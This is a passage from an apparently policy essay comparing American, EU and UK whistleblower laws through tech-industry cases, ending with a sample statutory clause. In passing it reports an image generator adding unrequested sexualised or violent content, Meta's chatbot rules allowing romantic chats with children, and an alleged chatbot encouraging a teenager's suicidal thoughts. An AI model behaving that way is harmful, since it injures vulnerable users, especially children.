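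If Haugen had still worked at Facebook, section 1102.5 would have protected her for telling a government agency about a suspected breach of federal law, but not for giving documents to a newspaper. Her lawyer told CBS News that the Dodd-Frank Act shielded her from lawsuits. The Act bars employers from retaliating against people for reporting to the SEC, but it doesn't cover what they give the press.

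SB 53 would not have covered any of these complaints, because none of them describes a weapon, an escaped model or a crime committed by an AI system.

S. 1792, the federal bill, fits her case better. It covers former staff and disclosures made to Congress, and she had internal research showing both a specific danger to teenagers' health and the company's failure to respond. Facebook might invoke the bill's exclusion for common commercial products, but she could reply that the algorithms choosing what teenagers see use machine learning.

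In Europe, she could report under consumer law that Facebook had misled parents about Instagram's safety. The EU's Digital Services Act fits her subject more closely because it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to minors. But it is less clear whether the Directive covers reports about that Act, so she would do better to cite consumer law too.

Instagram paused its plan for a children's version in September 2021, soon after the Journal's first stories. The SEC would not tell CBS News whether it was investigating, and it appears never to have brought a public case on Haugen's complaints. Shareholders sued two months after the Journal's stories. Their complaint, reproduced in the Ohio Attorney General's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2021), relies on Haugen's documents. In September 2024 a judge let part of the case go ahead. According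 to Courthouse News, the judge found that the shareholders had adequately alleged false or misleading statements, mainly about Instagram and children.

### Where the investor argument fails

The SEC polices what companies say, so a whistleblower has little to report to it if a company says little about safety. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v Moab* that investors cannot sue a company under the main anti-fraud rule merely for staying silent. A company that has made a misleading statement can also correct it by adding a warning to its annual report, without changing the product. Any money that shareholders win goes to them, not to the injured teenagers.

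Fraud is harder to report at private companies. Fraud rules apply when these companies sell shares, but they publish far less than public companies do, and a safety engineer seldom sees what the finance team told a venture fund. Sarbanes-Oxley's worker protections also mainly cover public companies.

Investors also don't care equally about every victim. Haugen's complaint about ethnic violence quotes an internal finding that Facebook had no software to detect much of the anti-Muslim hate in Hindi and Bengali. Terrible harm in a market with little advertising revenue could have little effect on the share price. Amnesty International (2025) and other groups still tried the argument in January 2025 on behalf of a Rohingya man from Myanmar, asking the SEC to investigate whether Meta (formerly Facebook) had misled investors about its role in the atrocities of 2017, which the United States classifies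 as genocide. They would have to persuade the SEC that investors would have wanted to know about that role.

Even a worker at a large public company can lose protection by describing the problem in the wrong terms. Attaullah Baig, who managed security at Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, warned his superiors about weak cybersecurity. He filed a form with the SEC in November 2024 and told Mark Zuckerberg about the filing the next month. Meta later dismissed him. WhatsApp said he was a poor performer who had gone public with "distorted claims", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*.

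Baig sued under Sarbanes-Oxley. A judge dismissed the claim in March 2026 because his security reports did not concern internal accounting controls (Kim, 2026, *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*). Baig had also raised possible breaches of a Federal Trade Commission order, but the judge saw no protected report of fraud or securities violations (Daily Journal, 2026, *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed*). Baig rewrote the complaint, and on 27 November 2026 a judge let it proceed, finding it plausible that executives knew or suspected he had accused Meta of misleading investors about privacy (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*).

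Baig needed eight months and several drafts to show that his security report also concerned investors. Haugen's lawyers framed her report that way from the start. Most engineers who email a manager about a dangerous product don't mention shareholders.

### Zhang and the fake supporters of foreign governments

Sophie Zhang worked on Facebook's fake engagement team, whose main job was removing spam. She told the UK Parliament that she had investigated political manipulation "in my spare time". She found governments using fake accounts to influence their own citizens, including in Honduras and Azerbaijan, and pressed managers to act. Facebook fired her in September 2020, citing poor performance. When she left, she wrote an internal memo saying that the company had been slow to respond. BuzzFeed News obtained the memo and reported that she had turned down $64,000 in severance pay to avoid signing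 a non-disparagement agreement. In 2021 she told her story to the Guardian. Facebook told the newspaper that it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities and its efforts against abuse.

All four laws let workers report to managers, but the subject of her reports meant that none would have reliably protected her. No American statute generally requires a company to remove a foreign government's fake accounts, so she would struggle to name a violation under section 1102.5. People ran the accounts, so S. 1792 would cover her only if she could tie the danger to AI, for instance to the software that recommended the posts. The Directive's annex lists no law that obviously prohibits a Honduran politician from deceiving Hondurans. She also wouldn't count as a covered employee under SB 53, because the investigations weren't her responsibility.

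She later said she had given an American law enforcement agency documents about possible crimes. Section 1102.5 might protect that disclosure if she reasonably believed the documents showed a violation of American law.

Zhang's findings did reach the SEC through someone else. Haugen's complaint about ethnic violence cites a former data scientist, evidently Zhang, who had found political manipulation in dozens of countries. Haugen contrasted those findings with Facebook's public assurances, so what Zhang had reported as harm to voters became evidence for a claim that Facebook misled investors.

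Facebook took nearly a year to remove the Honduran network after she reported it. It removed the Azerbaijani one in October 2020, more than a year after her report but only weeks after BuzzFeed published the memo. The publicity may have sped up that removal, though an investigation was already under way.

In October 2021 Zhang gave evidence on Britain's draft Online Safety Bill. Dean Russell, an MP, asked whether legal liability would have made Facebook act overnight instead of in ten months. She said that the bill dealt with harm in the United Kingdom, and she thought it highly unlikely that Honduras or Azerbaijan would force Facebook to remove their own governments' networks. A whistleblower law that covers only legal violations has the same weakness, because it cannot protect a report about harm that a country's own government is causing and will not forbid.

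### Jones and the image generator

Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* reports that Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his free time. He found that it could add sexualised or violent content that the user had not requested. For example, the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexually objectified image of a woman. He warned Microsoft in December 2023 and repeatedly asked it to withdraw the tool or change its age rating so parents would know it was for adults.

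On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. He published the letter to the Commission on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Microsoft thanked him for testing its technology and said it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels", according to Fortune (2024).

Jones's letter to the Commission would satisfy section 1102.5 and S. 1792 because he criticised the marketing as well as the pictures. According to KTVZ, he said Microsoft was presenting the tool as safe for children despite known risks. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so he could reasonably suspect a violation. If he had complained only that the pictures were offensive, he would have needed S. 1792's danger clause, and an offensive picture is a weak example of a danger to public health. A European engineer could report a misleading age rating under consumer law. SB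 53 would not protect Jones, since the pictures threaten no mass casualties and testing the tool was not his main job.

Consumer deception is in some ways a better legal basis for a report than investor deception, because it applies to private companies and nobody has to show that the share price might move. But the company must still have made a misleading claim or done something that a consumer agency would treat as unfair.

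Jones's LinkedIn post would be the weak point in a lawsuit. No American law in the comparison protects publication, so if Microsoft had punished him, it could say it did so for the post and not for the letter. He was still employed when he wrote, and Microsoft did change the product. Within days, CNBC, which had tried similar prompts, reported that the company was blocking several of them, though others still produced violent images. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed receiving the letter but did not comment further.

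### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff what the company's chatbots could do. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* reports that the document allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though it forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed them to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

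Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were erroneous and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. It did not comment on the passage about race.

Reuters did not name whoever supplied the document. If Meta identified and fired the source, Section 1102.5, SB 53 and S. 1792 would not protect that person, because the disclosure was to the press. The Directive might protect the source under its exception for imminent or manifest dangers. A rule that let chatbots flirt with children every day fits that exception much better than Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool does.

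She would have had a good case if she had taken the passages about children to California's attorney general, who could treat them as an unfair practice. The passage about race would be harder to report, because a company probably breaks no American law when its chatbot writes a racist paragraph on request. In Europe, she could argue that the rules exploited children's age in breach of Article 5 of the AI Act, but she would have to show that significant harm was likely.

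Yet the leak to the press got the quickest result. The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley demanded Meta's records and complained that the company had retreated only when the rules came to light (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). Meta soon stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers. According to The Decoder (2025), a spokesperson admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new limits interim changes. Instagram and Microsoft also retreated soon after news stories. American whistleblower laws therefore don't cover disclosures to the press, which seem to have changed products fastest.

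### Research on children in virtual reality

In May 2025, six current and former Meta researchers gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents. They also went to the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission, according to Whistleblower Aid (2025), the non-profit that represented them. Two of them testified to a Senate subcommittee that September.

Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, described a survey in which 44 percent of users of Meta's virtual reality headsets reported some harm in the previous three weeks. Much of this was rudeness, but 14 percent reported physical sexual advances. Women reported more sexual harassment and more distress than men. He said Meta's lawyers removed the questions about emotional harm from later surveys because the company considered the answers too risky to have. He also said that in Germany, researchers learned of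 sexual demands made to underage children, and Meta told him to erase the evidence.

Savage (2025) said in *Statement of Cayce Savage* that children in virtual reality commonly encountered bullying and sexual solicitation. She could not give a percentage because Meta would not let her measure it.

Meta called the disclosures "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, that lawyers never edited results, and that privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn (2025) replied in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that the German interview had been with a mother, who agreed to it, and that researchers had recorded nothing that would identify her child. He also pointed out that the six whistleblowers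 had carried out many of the studies Meta counted.

Hiding research from the public is not illegal in itself, and the people harassing the children were other users. The researchers' strongest claim is that Meta violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13. For services not aimed at children, the law applies only when the company actually knows the user's age. A company can therefore benefit if its researchers never ask how old users are, since there may then be no violation for employees to report. The Meta researchers said the company did know. Whistleblower Aid quotes Sattizahn calling the presence of young children an "open secret", and Savage testified that Meta's leaders talked about their own children using the headsets.

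That should be enough for a reasonable belief under section 1102.5, which also expressly protects testimony to a public body conducting an inquiry. SB 53 does not cover the subject. In Europe, the researchers could report misuse of children's data to a data protection authority.

S. 1792 would protect these researchers only weakly, although it covers reports to Congress and its author, Grassley, took up their case. COPPA is a federal law, but Meta could argue that a virtual room full of unsupervised children has nothing to do with developing or using AI. A colleague who studied Meta's smart glasses would have a better argument, because the glasses contain an AI assistant. Congress could avoid this problem by writing a whistleblower law for technology workers in general, though such a bill would probably attract more opponents.

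### What happened to the researchers

Savage left Meta in 2023. Sattizahn says the company fired him in April 2024 after he clashed with managers over limits on research, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Two of the others, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, stayed at Meta and kept their names secret. Meta dismissed DeFriez in January 2026 and Sevedge that May. Grassley (2026) attached their lawyers' account to a letter asking Meta to explain. The lawyers say each had excellent reviews and was the only person on his team to lose his job. Meta attributed DeFriez's dismissal to a reorganisation.

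Both men would have to show that Meta knew or suspected who they were. Their lawyers offer a lot of circumstantial evidence that it did. The men's statements described their jobs, the Washington Post quoted a message a Meta lawyer had sent to DeFriez, and Meta logs which employees open which files. Meta's lawyers had also tried to get Sattizahn to confirm the men's identities during a trial in New Mexico. Anonymity kept them employed for a while, but it has made retaliation harder to prove.

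Sarbanes-Oxley may already protect DeFriez and Sevedge. It covers employees of public companies who tell Congress about suspected shareholder fraud, and Whistleblower Aid's clients alleged that Meta's leaders had lied to shareholders. Baig's experience suggests that Meta will dispute whether their reports were about fraud.

The disclosures helped states more than they changed Meta's products. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and endangered children, and awarded the state $375 million. Hughes (2026), in *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases*, says documents taken by whistleblowers were crucial to the attorneys general's cases against the company. Sattizahn and Savage both testified that Meta responded to Haugen's 2021 disclosures by censoring research, so that later studies recorded less of the harm. Meta disputes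 this. If Sattizahn and Savage are right, the disclosures had the opposite effect inside Meta from the one Haugen wanted, because they made it harder for later researchers to gather evidence like hers.

### Many separate injuries

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI's systems had detected warning signs. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to sources of help. The company introduced parental controls after the suit.

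The parents' complaint cites California statutes, including the crime of encouraging suicide. An employee who monitored those warning signs and reasonably suspected the same violations could have relied on section 1102.5 to alert the authorities. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter from whistleblower groups to Congress, therefore goes too far when it says no employee would have had legal protection to report such concerns outside the company.

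But much of the lawsuit rests on negligence and defective design, claims that judges developed. Section 1102.5 covers breaches of statutes, rules and regulations. So an employee who believed only that the product was carelessly designed would probably have had no protection, even though a jury could order her employer to pay damages for the careless design.

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, she could now report a failure by OpenAI to follow its procedure.

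SB 53 would not help her, however many cases she found, because under its single-incident rule each conversation would be a separate incident. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in distress without a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure harm that ChatGPT caused, but it does show how many people a small fault in its responses could affect.

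Sattizahn's research on Facebook Marketplace raises the same problem, though it doesn't involve a chatbot. In one survey, 0.16 percent of users reported physical threats or assaults in the past month, which he extrapolated to 1.6 million reports a month among roughly a billion active shoppers. Surveys of rare events are unreliable, and the category mixes threats with attacks. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, 16,000 people a month would be affected, and SB 53 would treat that total no differently from a single threat.

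This excludes the kind of evidence insiders are best placed to provide. A parent can describe what happened to one child, but usually only the company can see how often it happens, whether a product change made it more common, and whether managers knew. Haugen and the virtual reality researchers disclosed percentages from internal studies, which rarely point to any one incident.

The monitoring employee would do better under S. 1792. A rate helps show that a danger is substantial, and if the company's software flagged users at risk and nobody acted, she could report a failure to respond. In Europe, developers of the most advanced models must track and report serious incidents. The AI Act counts the death of one person as a serious incident, so she could report the company for failing to disclose even one death.

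### The four laws compared

In the table, "role" means that the law doesn't protect people in the worker's job. The European answers assume that a worker who went to an agency went to a European one.

| Disclosure | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | S. 1792 | EU Directive with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen's complaints to the SEC | Yes | No: subject | Probably | Yes, under consumer law |
| Haugen's documents for the press | No: recipient | No: subject and recipient | No: recipient | Only in limited circumstances |
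| Zhang's reports to managers | Doubtful: subject | No: subject and role | Doubtful: subject | No: subject |
| Jones's letter to the Federal Trade Commission | Yes | No: subject and role | Yes | Yes, under consumer law |
| Jones's LinkedIn post | No: recipient | No: subject, role and recipient | No: recipient | Only in limited circumstances |
| Leak of Meta's chatbot rules to Reuters | No: recipient | No: subject and recipient | No: recipient | Possibly, because of the danger to children |
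| Virtual reality researchers' evidence to Congress and agencies | Yes, under children's privacy law | No: subject | Doubtful: subject | Yes, under data protection law |
| Supposed warning to the attorney general about chatbot users at risk | Yes, if she suspected a breach of a statute | No: subject (no single incident) | Yes, if the company failed to respond | Yes, under the duties on advanced models |

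## Should AI whistleblower protection stop at catastrophic danger?

The danger clause in SB 53, California's law on the largest AI models, would not have protected Gebru, Haugen, Jones or anyone else who spoke up about a biased or harmful product. People who favour a narrow law can reply that other laws exist for such cases, since discrimination is already illegal and workers can already report it, and that a new law should deal with dangers that no law forbids. They add that a wider law would attract weak reports and expose trade secrets, and that the people who manage a risk report it best. They also argue that "rights abuse" is too vague for a court to apply and that modest bills are more likely to pass than ambitious ones.

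Few people hold all of these views, and some who hold one or two of them want a much wider law than SB 53.

### Discrimination is already illegal

Supporters of SB 53 said its whistleblower sections would fill a gap. Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, and several technology equity groups wrote a letter to legislators, which is quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly vote. They relied on the governor's experts, who had pointed out that a company can take a clear risk, and break its own policies, without breaking any law. The Institute for Law and AI also calls this the most important gap in California's whistleblower protections.

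California's section 1102.5 already protects an employee who reports illegal bias. But Elena, the Georgia worker who reported a face-recognition tool, has no such statute protecting her. If a state like Georgia copied SB 53 and did nothing else, it would protect a weapons tester but still let companies fire people for reporting illegal discrimination.

The argument also doesn't justify such a high threshold. If the aim is to protect reports of serious harms that no law forbids, a threshold of 51 people killed or injured at once leaves out most of them. The Institute for Law and AI imagines a model that gives excellent guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. SB 53 lists only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the danger clause would not cover an employee who reported this model, however many people the bombs could kill.

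Some serious harms to people's rights are lawful. The EU bans software that infers workers' emotions from their voices, for example, but an American employer can usually buy it. A worker who thinks such software is causing people to lose their jobs for no good reason may have neither a legal violation nor a danger to anyone's life to report.

Dividing reports between two laws also assumes that workers know which law covers their report. Between 2013 and 2015 an automated system in Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. A state review later found that 93 percent of the fraud findings it checked were wrong. An engineer who noticed the errors in 2014 might not have known which law they broke. Michigan's courts were still dealing with the consequences in 2022.

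Many workers misunderstand whistleblower law. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, cites an older finding that 63 percent of UK workers either did not know that whistleblowers had legal protection or wrongly believed that they had none. Luskin worries that SB 53's high threshold will discourage people who suspect that their concern falls short of it. The Institute for Law and AI argues, in favour of new laws, that news coverage of a statute can encourage workers to speak up, even those whom older laws already protect. But that coverage could discourage workers from reporting other harms if it gave them the impression that AI whistleblowing is only about mass casualties.

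### Would a wider law bring in weak reports?

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, another co-sponsor of SB 53, defended its limits to the San Francisco Public Press. He argued that if the law protected too many people, far more of them might "take advantage of this in an unfair way to the companies". The same worry applies to expanding the list of problems workers can report, though Gandhi was talking about who can report.

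The largest study of internal reports indicates that companies have less to fear than he suggests. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports that staff had made to more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from a firm that runs hotlines for employers. When use of a company's reporting system was one standard deviation higher, the company had 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 9.1 percent less in settlements, according to the estimates quoted in Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The association was stronger over three years.

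The authors concluded that a large number of reports may mean that managers hear about problems early enough to fix them, and not necessarily that the company has more problems.

However, this correlation may not be causal, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less. The study also compared companies by how much staff used internal hotlines, not by what the law allowed staff to report, so it doesn't show how many poor reports a wider law would bring to a regulator. It is still evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of abuse.

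Excluding tips from two prolific senders, the number of tips to the SEC rose by more than a third in the year to September 2025, from roughly 11,000 to 15,000. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 tips that year, and those two people sent about 12,000 of them. They had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, puts the overall rise at about 8 percent, which implies a total of about 25,000 tips in the earlier year.

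Anyone in the world can send the SEC a tip, and successful tipsters can earn a share of the money the agency collects. Over half of the tips alleged market manipulation or fraudulent offerings of securities, which ordinary investors can report as easily as employees can. A law that only protects workers from dismissal offers no reward for speculative reports, so it should attract fewer of them.

The number of awards is a poor measure of the quality of the tips. The SEC rewarded 48 people that year and refused 275, but it pays only in large cases, often years after the tip. To curb abuse, it can permanently bar someone from the programme after three frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people that year. The bar applies to frivolous award claims, though, and may not stop anyone from sending thousands of tips.

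The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator with a wide remit and no minimum number of victims, seems to get useful information from its whistleblowers. An MP said in a July 2025 debate that over half of the whistleblowing reports to the authority in the previous year had led to regulatory action (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The authority counts writing to a firm or asking it for information as action, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds, but it isn't evidence that most reports were worthless.

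Totals for the EU's national authorities would be the best comparison, because these authorities take reports on many subjects. But governments only have to pass on figures they already have, and each country's law covers different subjects. A larger total in one country could reflect a law that covers more subjects, a better-known authority or more wrongdoing.

None of these figures separates a report's subject from the strength of its evidence, but a legislature can regulate the two separately. SB 53 covers a warning that a model might escape and kill a thousand people, however speculative, as long as the belief is reasonable. It does not cover Ruth's tests, which showed a credit model rejecting more Black applicants than comparable white ones, even though anyone can check the numbers. If anything, reports of catastrophic danger are likely to be more speculative, because the harm has not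 happened yet. Legislators who want to discourage weak reports should therefore pay more attention to the standard of belief than to the list of subjects.

Legislators can also punish lying directly. Britain's government has proposed an offence of knowingly making a false report to the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates major economic crime, according to Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026). A penalty for deliberate lies frightens an honest but mistaken worker much less than doubt about whether the law covers her subject.

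### Why AI workers stay silent

Limited evidence suggests that AI companies' staff are already reluctant to speak up, which would give the companies less reason to worry about a flood of reports. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an open call to the leading developers, draws on interviews with current and former staff. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", which would be harder to prove in court.

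These interviews are weak evidence of how common such fears are, because people who agree to speak to a campaign may be more discontented than their colleagues. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and intends to publish a report on the answers. The survey covers the concerns staff could raise, the barriers to raising them and the channels they would use. Since respondents choose to take part and can skip any question, including the name of their employer, the results will be better evidence of what kinds of obstacles exist than of how common they are.

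Some companies have made this sort of research harder. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

The accounting firm EY ran a much larger survey of workers in general, questioning 5,464 managers, board members and other staff in 53 countries and territories between October 2023 and January 2024. Among those who had used a whistleblowing hotline, 54 percent said they had faced pressure not to (Insurance Journal, 2024). EY did not explain what the pressure was, and staff at AI companies may have better or worse experiences.

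AIWI has also collected the stories of six named and 16 anonymous insiders from AI and other large technology companies. It credits one insider's reports to American regulators with contributing to the recall of two million vehicles, but SB 53's definition of catastrophe would exclude a series of separate road accidents. AIWI is an advocacy group and chose these stories, so they can't show what the average report is like, but they do show the kinds of reports a legislature could lose by protecting only those about catastrophes.

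### Trade secrets

Gandhi also worried about trade secrets. The Institute for Law and AI shares this concern, although it wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. It warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights or research secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees. Such a law might also protect someone who published details of a dangerous capability that criminals or hostile governments could copy.

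Both dangers come from whom the worker tells. An employee who sends confidential files to a competitor does the same damage whether the files concern bias or biological weapons. The Institute for Law and AI therefore suggests that, if companies fear for their secrets, legislators could protect only reports to a designated government office or hotline that can handle them securely.

Reports of catastrophic danger will often contain more sensitive material than reports of discrimination. A tester may have to reveal a model's answers to show that it helps with a pathogen. But she can usually show that a model scores women lower by sharing a table of scores and describing how she ran the test, without disclosing the model's weights. There are exceptions, such as a bias that a tester can demonstrate only with confidential training data.

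The companies have a reasonable point that if more people can report on more subjects, agencies will hold more confidential documents, and any office can suffer a leak or a hack. A legislature that expands the subjects workers can report on should also widen SB 53's exemption from public records requests, or a competitor could try to get the documents by requesting them.

### Who knows enough to report

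The best reason to limit SB 53's danger clause to covered employees is that they know what normal test results look like. A salesperson might see a routine safety test, in which staff deliberately provoke a model into behaving badly, and think the model has gone out of control.

That is a reason to examine what the worker knew, which the reasonable-belief test already does. Her job title is a poor measure of her knowledge. Zhang and Jones knew their subjects well, but neither would have met SB 53's definition.

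The definition also leaves out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press. They include many of the people who label data and test models, so they may be the first to see a problem. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, had supported an early draft of SB 53. She told the newspaper that the widest definition of a whistleblower protects both the people who speak up and the people the technology affects.

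Some companies have promised more in their own policies than California requires. Four AI companies confirmed for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if those people aren't certain. At least two of the four list contractors as protected. Companies say staff can raise concerns that include pressure to suppress safety concerns and differences between public claims and internal practice, neither of which has to involve a minimum number of deaths.

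A company policy is weaker than a law because the company can rewrite it, and a fired worker may be unable to enforce it in court. But these answers make it harder to argue that covering contractors and less serious concerns is unworkable.

### Is "rights abuse" too vague?

Supporters of wide protection sometimes use language too vague for a court to apply. *AI Companies*, a statement from Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that defends whistleblowers, describes AI's risks as running from loss of control to product safety and "unfairness or inequitable outcomes". This is a sensible description of what AI can do to people, but if "inequitable outcomes" were a legal test, neither a worker nor her employer could tell whether the law protected her from dismissal.

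But the narrow wording has attracted the same complaint. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53 partly because it thought the definition of catastrophic risk left "room for subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators", and it singled out the part about models that evade human control. The victim threshold is also hard to apply, because a worker still has to predict how many people a single future incident might harm.

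Several existing laws protect wide categories of report without relying on an abstract idea of rights. Section 1102.5 has the simplest wording and leaves discrimination statutes to define discrimination. California's law for health facilities lets workers and patients report suspected unsafe care or conditions that may not break any law. In Europe, the GDPR restricts automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Courts and regulators have applied that standard since 2018, and it could help a drafter identify which AI decisions are serious enough to matter.

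### Britain's list of wrongdoing

Britain has a longer list that has been in use since 1999. A British worker must reasonably believe that her information shows wrongdoing of a listed type, in the past, present or likely future. Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government’s New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026) sets out the types:

- a criminal offence;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
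- a danger to someone's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- sexual harassment;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

The list combines violation-based and danger-based protection. An engineer who reports a biased hiring tool can rely on the breach of a legal obligation, because the Equality Act prohibits discrimination in hiring. An employee who reports a chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves can rely on the danger to health, even if only one user is at risk.

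To filter out private grievances, the law separately requires the worker to reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest. Employment tribunals consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, how serious it is, who is responsible and what interests are at stake, so a judge can take the number of victims into account without a fixed cut-off. Stephenson Harwood explains that some people find the test too vague. According to National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status* (2026), the government wants to keep the test and has noted that parties rarely dispute it in practice because case law has made it clear enough. That is some evidence that courts can make a flexible standard workable, although it took them years.

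Parliament added sexual harassment to the UK's list of wrongdoing that whistleblowers can report in April 2026. The UK government's factsheet *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers* explains that workers previously had to fit a report of harassment under another heading, such as danger to health and safety. Many such reports already qualified, so the change mainly made this clear to workers and employers. A legislature could likewise name discriminatory AI systems in a whistleblower law, even where a general law already covers reports about them.

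On 12 October 2026 the government opened a consultation on the whole system, which runs until 8 January 2027. One question is whether the list adequately covers risks from increasingly capable AI, including risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. Littler Mendelson expects the government to respond in 2027 (*UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform*, 2026). The law has not changed yet.

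The government's examples of AI risk all concern safety or security, much like SB 53's. But a new British category would join a list that already covers illegal discrimination and danger to one person, so a report outside the new category would usually fit another one. The new category would matter most for a danger that breaks no law and threatens no identifiable person's safety, such as a model that could help a foreign state steal military secrets. Neither the current list nor the government's examples would clearly cover lawful unfairness, such as a pricing model that charges poor customers more.

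The consultation also deals with weak reports. A worker who goes to a regulator must currently believe that her information is "substantially true", a requirement that doesn't apply if she tells only her employer. Ministers are considering whether to drop it. According to Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the requirement may deter people, but removing it could encourage more speculative allegations and burden regulators. Ministers can decide how sure a worker should be without excluding discrimination from what she may report.

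### A sample clause

Most reports of discrimination need no new definition, because a law that covers "any violation of Federal, State or local law" is enough. The harder task is to cover serious harm to people's rights that may be lawful. A clause for that purpose could read:

> An employer may not punish a worker for reporting a fault in an AI system that the employer develops, sells or uses, if the worker reports it to a government agency, a legislator or a person at the employer with authority to investigate. The worker must have reasonable cause to believe that (1) the fault denies people work, housing, credit, education, health care, insurance or public benefits, or exposes them to arrest or a false accusation; (2) it does so repeatedly, or will do so unless someone corrects it; and (3) either the system gets the facts of those people's cases wrong, or it disadvantages people with a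 characteristic that discrimination law protects and a practicable change would greatly reduce the disadvantage. This section applies whether or not the fault breaks a law, and however few people it affects.

The clause would have protected the engineer who noticed Michigan's false fraud accusations, without requiring her to work out which law the accusations broke. Because Ruth had found a fairer version of the credit model that worked almost as well, the clause would also protect her, even if federal regulators stopped treating unequal effects as discrimination.

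Suppose Omar processes loan applications at another lender. He sees that its model rejects 30 percent of applicants from a mostly Black district and 18 percent from the rest of the city. He has never seen how the model works. It may predict defaults accurately, and the gap may come from lower incomes in the district. He thinks the result is unjust and writes to a state agency, and the lender fires him.

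The clause doesn't protect Omar, because he has no reason to believe that a practicable change would reduce the gap. Removing that condition would help him, but incomes and credit histories differ on average between racial groups in America, so almost every lender's model would then have a reportable "fault". Employers could fairly complain that anyone with access to approval figures had gained special protection against dismissal. But keeping the condition leaves Omar unprotected because the lender controls the information, and a company could leave more of its staff in the same position by restricting who sees test results.

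A reasonable compromise would be to require less of workers who report internally. The law would protect Omar if he told the compliance department about the gap and believed in good faith that someone should check it. To be protected when going to the agency, he would need some evidence of an error or a better alternative. British law already requires more of workers who go to a regulator. If the lender did not act on his report, Omar would still have no protected way to go outside the company unless its response gave him reason to think that a fix existed.

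The sample clause deliberately leaves other people out. It would not help Elena, because collecting face scans without consent does not deny anyone a job or a loan. She needs protection for reporting breaches of state law. The clause also would not cover the pricing model, unless the higher prices effectively denied people something on the list, such as insurance.

An agency that receives a report about a lawful harm often can't order the company to change anything. But legislators need the information to decide whether the harm should remain lawful, so the clause includes them among the recipients. The Institute for Law and AI describes whistleblower laws as a cheap way for the public to get information that only insiders have. A state can't extend the federal trade secret immunity to reports about lawful harms, so even if a state clause saved a worker's job, she could still face a trade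 secrets lawsuit.

### Do narrow bills pass?

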